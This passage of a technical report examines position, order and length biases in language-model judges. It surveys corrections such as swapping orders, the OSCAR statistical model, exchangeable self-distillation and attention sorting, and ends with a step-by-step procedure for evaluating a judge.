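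When Bito and colleagues ranked recommendations, giving items in every position a similar chance of appearing near the top didn't necessarily make the model's preferences consistent. If shuffling the items five times produces very different rankings, the central ranking deserves little confidence.

### When the order carries meaning

Shuffling a debate can put a reply before the claim it answers, and shuffling a story can put an effect before its cause. Averaging the judge's verdicts then combines verdicts on several different texts, most of them less coherent than the original. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled debates, Llama 3 70B usually ranked them less accurately.

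A user can still swap the sides' labels, reverse the order in which the final question names the sides, and swap speeches that the debaters wrote at the same time. In the long IQ2 debates, the naming order affected GPT-4's verdicts far more than the speaking order did, so reversing the naming order may matter more than any change to the speeches.

Where the order can't be changed, a model can judge the text part by part, as Debatrix does with speeches. The judge then has less to search at a time, but it can miss links between the parts. Cutting financial documents into pieces helped models find more of the planted errors, but a larger share of the errors they reported were false alarms. A judge that sees one section at a time also can't assess a report's organisation, coverage or consistency.

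Another option is to score each item separately while keeping the full text in the prompt, as in Domhan and Zhu's method for translations. A copy of each argument would then appear in the same place, at the end of the prompt just before the verdict, but the original would stay where it was in the debate. As with translations, the total input grows quickly with length, and a debate with 39 arguments and 6,000 tokens would need about 234,000 input tokens. Separate scores can also drift or tie, because the judge never compares two arguments directly. No published study seems to have tested this method for ranking arguments.

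A version that uses fewer tokens would show the judge only the argument, the claim it answers and the replies to it. For the fifth argument in the sobriety debate, the judge would be shown that argument, the title claim and argument 6. But someone has to identify which arguments reply to which first, and the judge can't check whether another part of the debate undermines the argument.

A user can also repeat key passages at the end. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with buried maths problems, a second copy of the problem at the end almost restored the newer models' accuracy. Repetition at the beginning may be harmful, since *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the question before a set of documents worsened one model's weakness in the middle. In a debate, someone must decide which passages are key, and repeating more of one side's arguments could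 favour that side.

### Statistical correction

*OSCAR* corrects for order after the judging is finished. It ranks language models from many comparisons of their answers, so it doesn't rank the parts of a single text. For each comparison, it assumes

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ(s₁ − s₂) + position + length × L + family × F.

The scores s₁ and s₂ measure the overall quality of the two models, and γ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. L compares the answers' lengths. F is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own γ and its own position, length and family effects.

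Averaging a judge's choices over both orders still favors the better answer in the example below, but it can make the judge look much less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, a position effect of 2.2 on the log-odds scale. If one answer is better by 1 on this scale, the same judge without the position effect would pick it 73% of the time. The biased judge picks it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, for an average of 60%.

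For small differences in quality, averaging multiplies the apparent sensitivity by

1 − D²,

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the judge appears to have 36% of its true sensitivity. Anyone who combines several judges and gives less weight to insensitive ones could therefore discard a judge that recognises quality well.

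The researchers reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets with 10 to 20 judges each. In one dataset, they estimated position effects on some questions and sensitivity on others. Across 15 judges, the observed loss of sensitivity matched 1 − D² almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over both orders left the median judge with 93% of its adjusted sensitivity, but left Llama-4-Scout with only 54%.

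Adding the position effect reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. Length and family effects helped less. On MT-Bench, the correction moved GPT-4 above Claude-v1, matching the ranking from human votes. That ranking has only six models, so a single swap is weak evidence. *OSCAR* also picked the best model in 96 of 100 simulations, but the simulated judges had the kinds of bias the method corrects.

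The correction assumes that a judge's position effect is constant on the log-odds scale, so it would be wrong for the judge that overlooks flaws only in the text it reads first. It also needs comparisons that allow the effects to be distinguished. If the better model always comes first, for example, no calculation can separate its quality from the advantage of its position.

Family effects can be impossible to identify even when the order varies. Suppose two models from different families are compared, and the same two models act as judges. If each judge picks each model half the time, the models may be equally good, or one may be better and both judges biased against it by just enough to hide the difference. A judge from a third family would help distinguish these explanations.

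The same problem affects length when each item appears at only one length. In the tests in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, even 26 times as many comparisons did not show how much of an item's success came from its length. Writing each item in a short and a long version of equal quality solved the problem. A few trusted labels can show whether a correction helps, and correcting without them can make the results worse. On a set of news summaries where longer ones tended to be better, adjusting for length reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

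Position bias is easier to identify when the order can change. *BayesJudge* used swapped pairs to estimate each judge's position effect. *DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the judges with people's preferences. In a single debate, however, each argument appears in only one place, so a low rank could reflect a weak argument or a bad position. Correcting for position therefore requires other debates or a trusted reference.

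### Changing the model

Exchangeable self-distillation, which Ma and colleagues published in November 2026, trains a model to give the same answer wherever the relevant document appears. Each training example has a question and 20 documents, one of which contains the answer. The researchers put that document in a random place and shuffle the others, so the model can't use position to find it. The target is the answer the model gives when it reads only the relevant document.

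The training changes only a small set of added weights. For Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, it used 2,287 examples and took 51 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 735 test questions, by the position of the relevant document.

| Vicuna-7B | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
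| Standard prompt, after | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| Short-answer prompt, before | 54.0 | 46.0 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Short-answer prompt, after | 53.1 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 59.5 |

Accuracy no longer dipped in the middle, and the lowest accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points. But with the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst positions narrowed only from 11.3 points to 10.6, because the model now did better towards the end. Accuracy improved in all 12 comparisons, which covered six models of up to 32 billion parameters, and became significantly more even in nine.

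The researchers tested the method on question answering, retrieval and general language tasks, but not on judging. Its training target depends on knowing which document contains the answer, and a debate has no single relevant argument. A version for judges would need another target, such as the average of the verdicts a judge gives when it reads two reports in each order.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) instead changes the model's attention mask and position information so that shuffling a list has almost no effect on the ranking. The tests used film and book recommendations. A model that judges debates would need a different design, because it has to account for which argument came first.

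Attention sorting requires no training and usually runs for five rounds. In each round, it measures how much attention the model pays to each document when it starts to answer, then moves the documents with the most attention to the end. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (June 2026), Tang, Hu and colleagues tried to replace the five rounds with one. They estimated how attention varied with position among documents that were probably irrelevant, then removed that pattern before sorting.

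| Accuracy on 600 questions | Llama 2 7B (32K) | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction did nothing for one model, and for the other it closed 37% of the gap between one round and five. The researchers chose its settings using the same questions they report results on, which should have made it look better, so the negative result is fairly convincing for these two old models. An automated research system ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

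This test also covered only question answering. Sorting by attention would put a debate out of order, and an argument that attracts attention isn't necessarily a strong one.

### A procedure for using a judge today

No study has tested the following steps together on long ordered text, but each has some evidence behind it.

1. List what can change places without changing the meaning, such as two reports, the sides' labels or the names in the final question. Keep speeches and sections in their original order, because reordering usually made debate rankings less accurate.

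2. Test the judge on about 100 pairs of the texts it will actually judge, which gives an inconsistency rate with a standard error of at most five points. Results on short answers don't carry over reliably. GPT-4o-mini was far less consistent on long creative texts than on MT-Bench.

3. Run the same prompt twice before swapping anything, as Shi and colleagues did with repeated runs, to separate random changes from order effects. Use pairs of different texts, since judges can tie identical ones and still favour a position.

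4. Compare reasoning settings in the same test. Longer reasoning made judges more reliable on experiment designs, but it made Qwen3-32B less consistent on medical reviews.

5. Judge every pair in both orders. Average the scores or probabilities if the judge provides them. Otherwise, treat a disagreement as undecided and send important cases to a person, because calling it a tie cost up to 11 points of accuracy on pairs with a clear winner.

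6. For a list of independent items, start with five shuffles, which gave most of the benefit of 20 in sorting and passage ranking. Add more if the rankings disagree.

7. For a debate or a long report, have the judge read the whole text once, then ask about each part separately with the full text still in the prompt. In translations, this kept the number of reported errors much more stable as the texts grew. The reading of the whole text is still necessary for organisation and missing material.

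8. Check for length preference in both directions, with padded and shortened versions of the same text. Some judges favour longer answers, while the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested often rejected better answers after padding. Where the user controls the writing, a length limit like the one Khan and colleagues set for debaters is simpler than a correction afterwards.

9. Have people judge a sample, and compare the judge's errors by position and length. Consistency alone is not enough. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge of creative writing, but many of its consistent verdicts were wrong.
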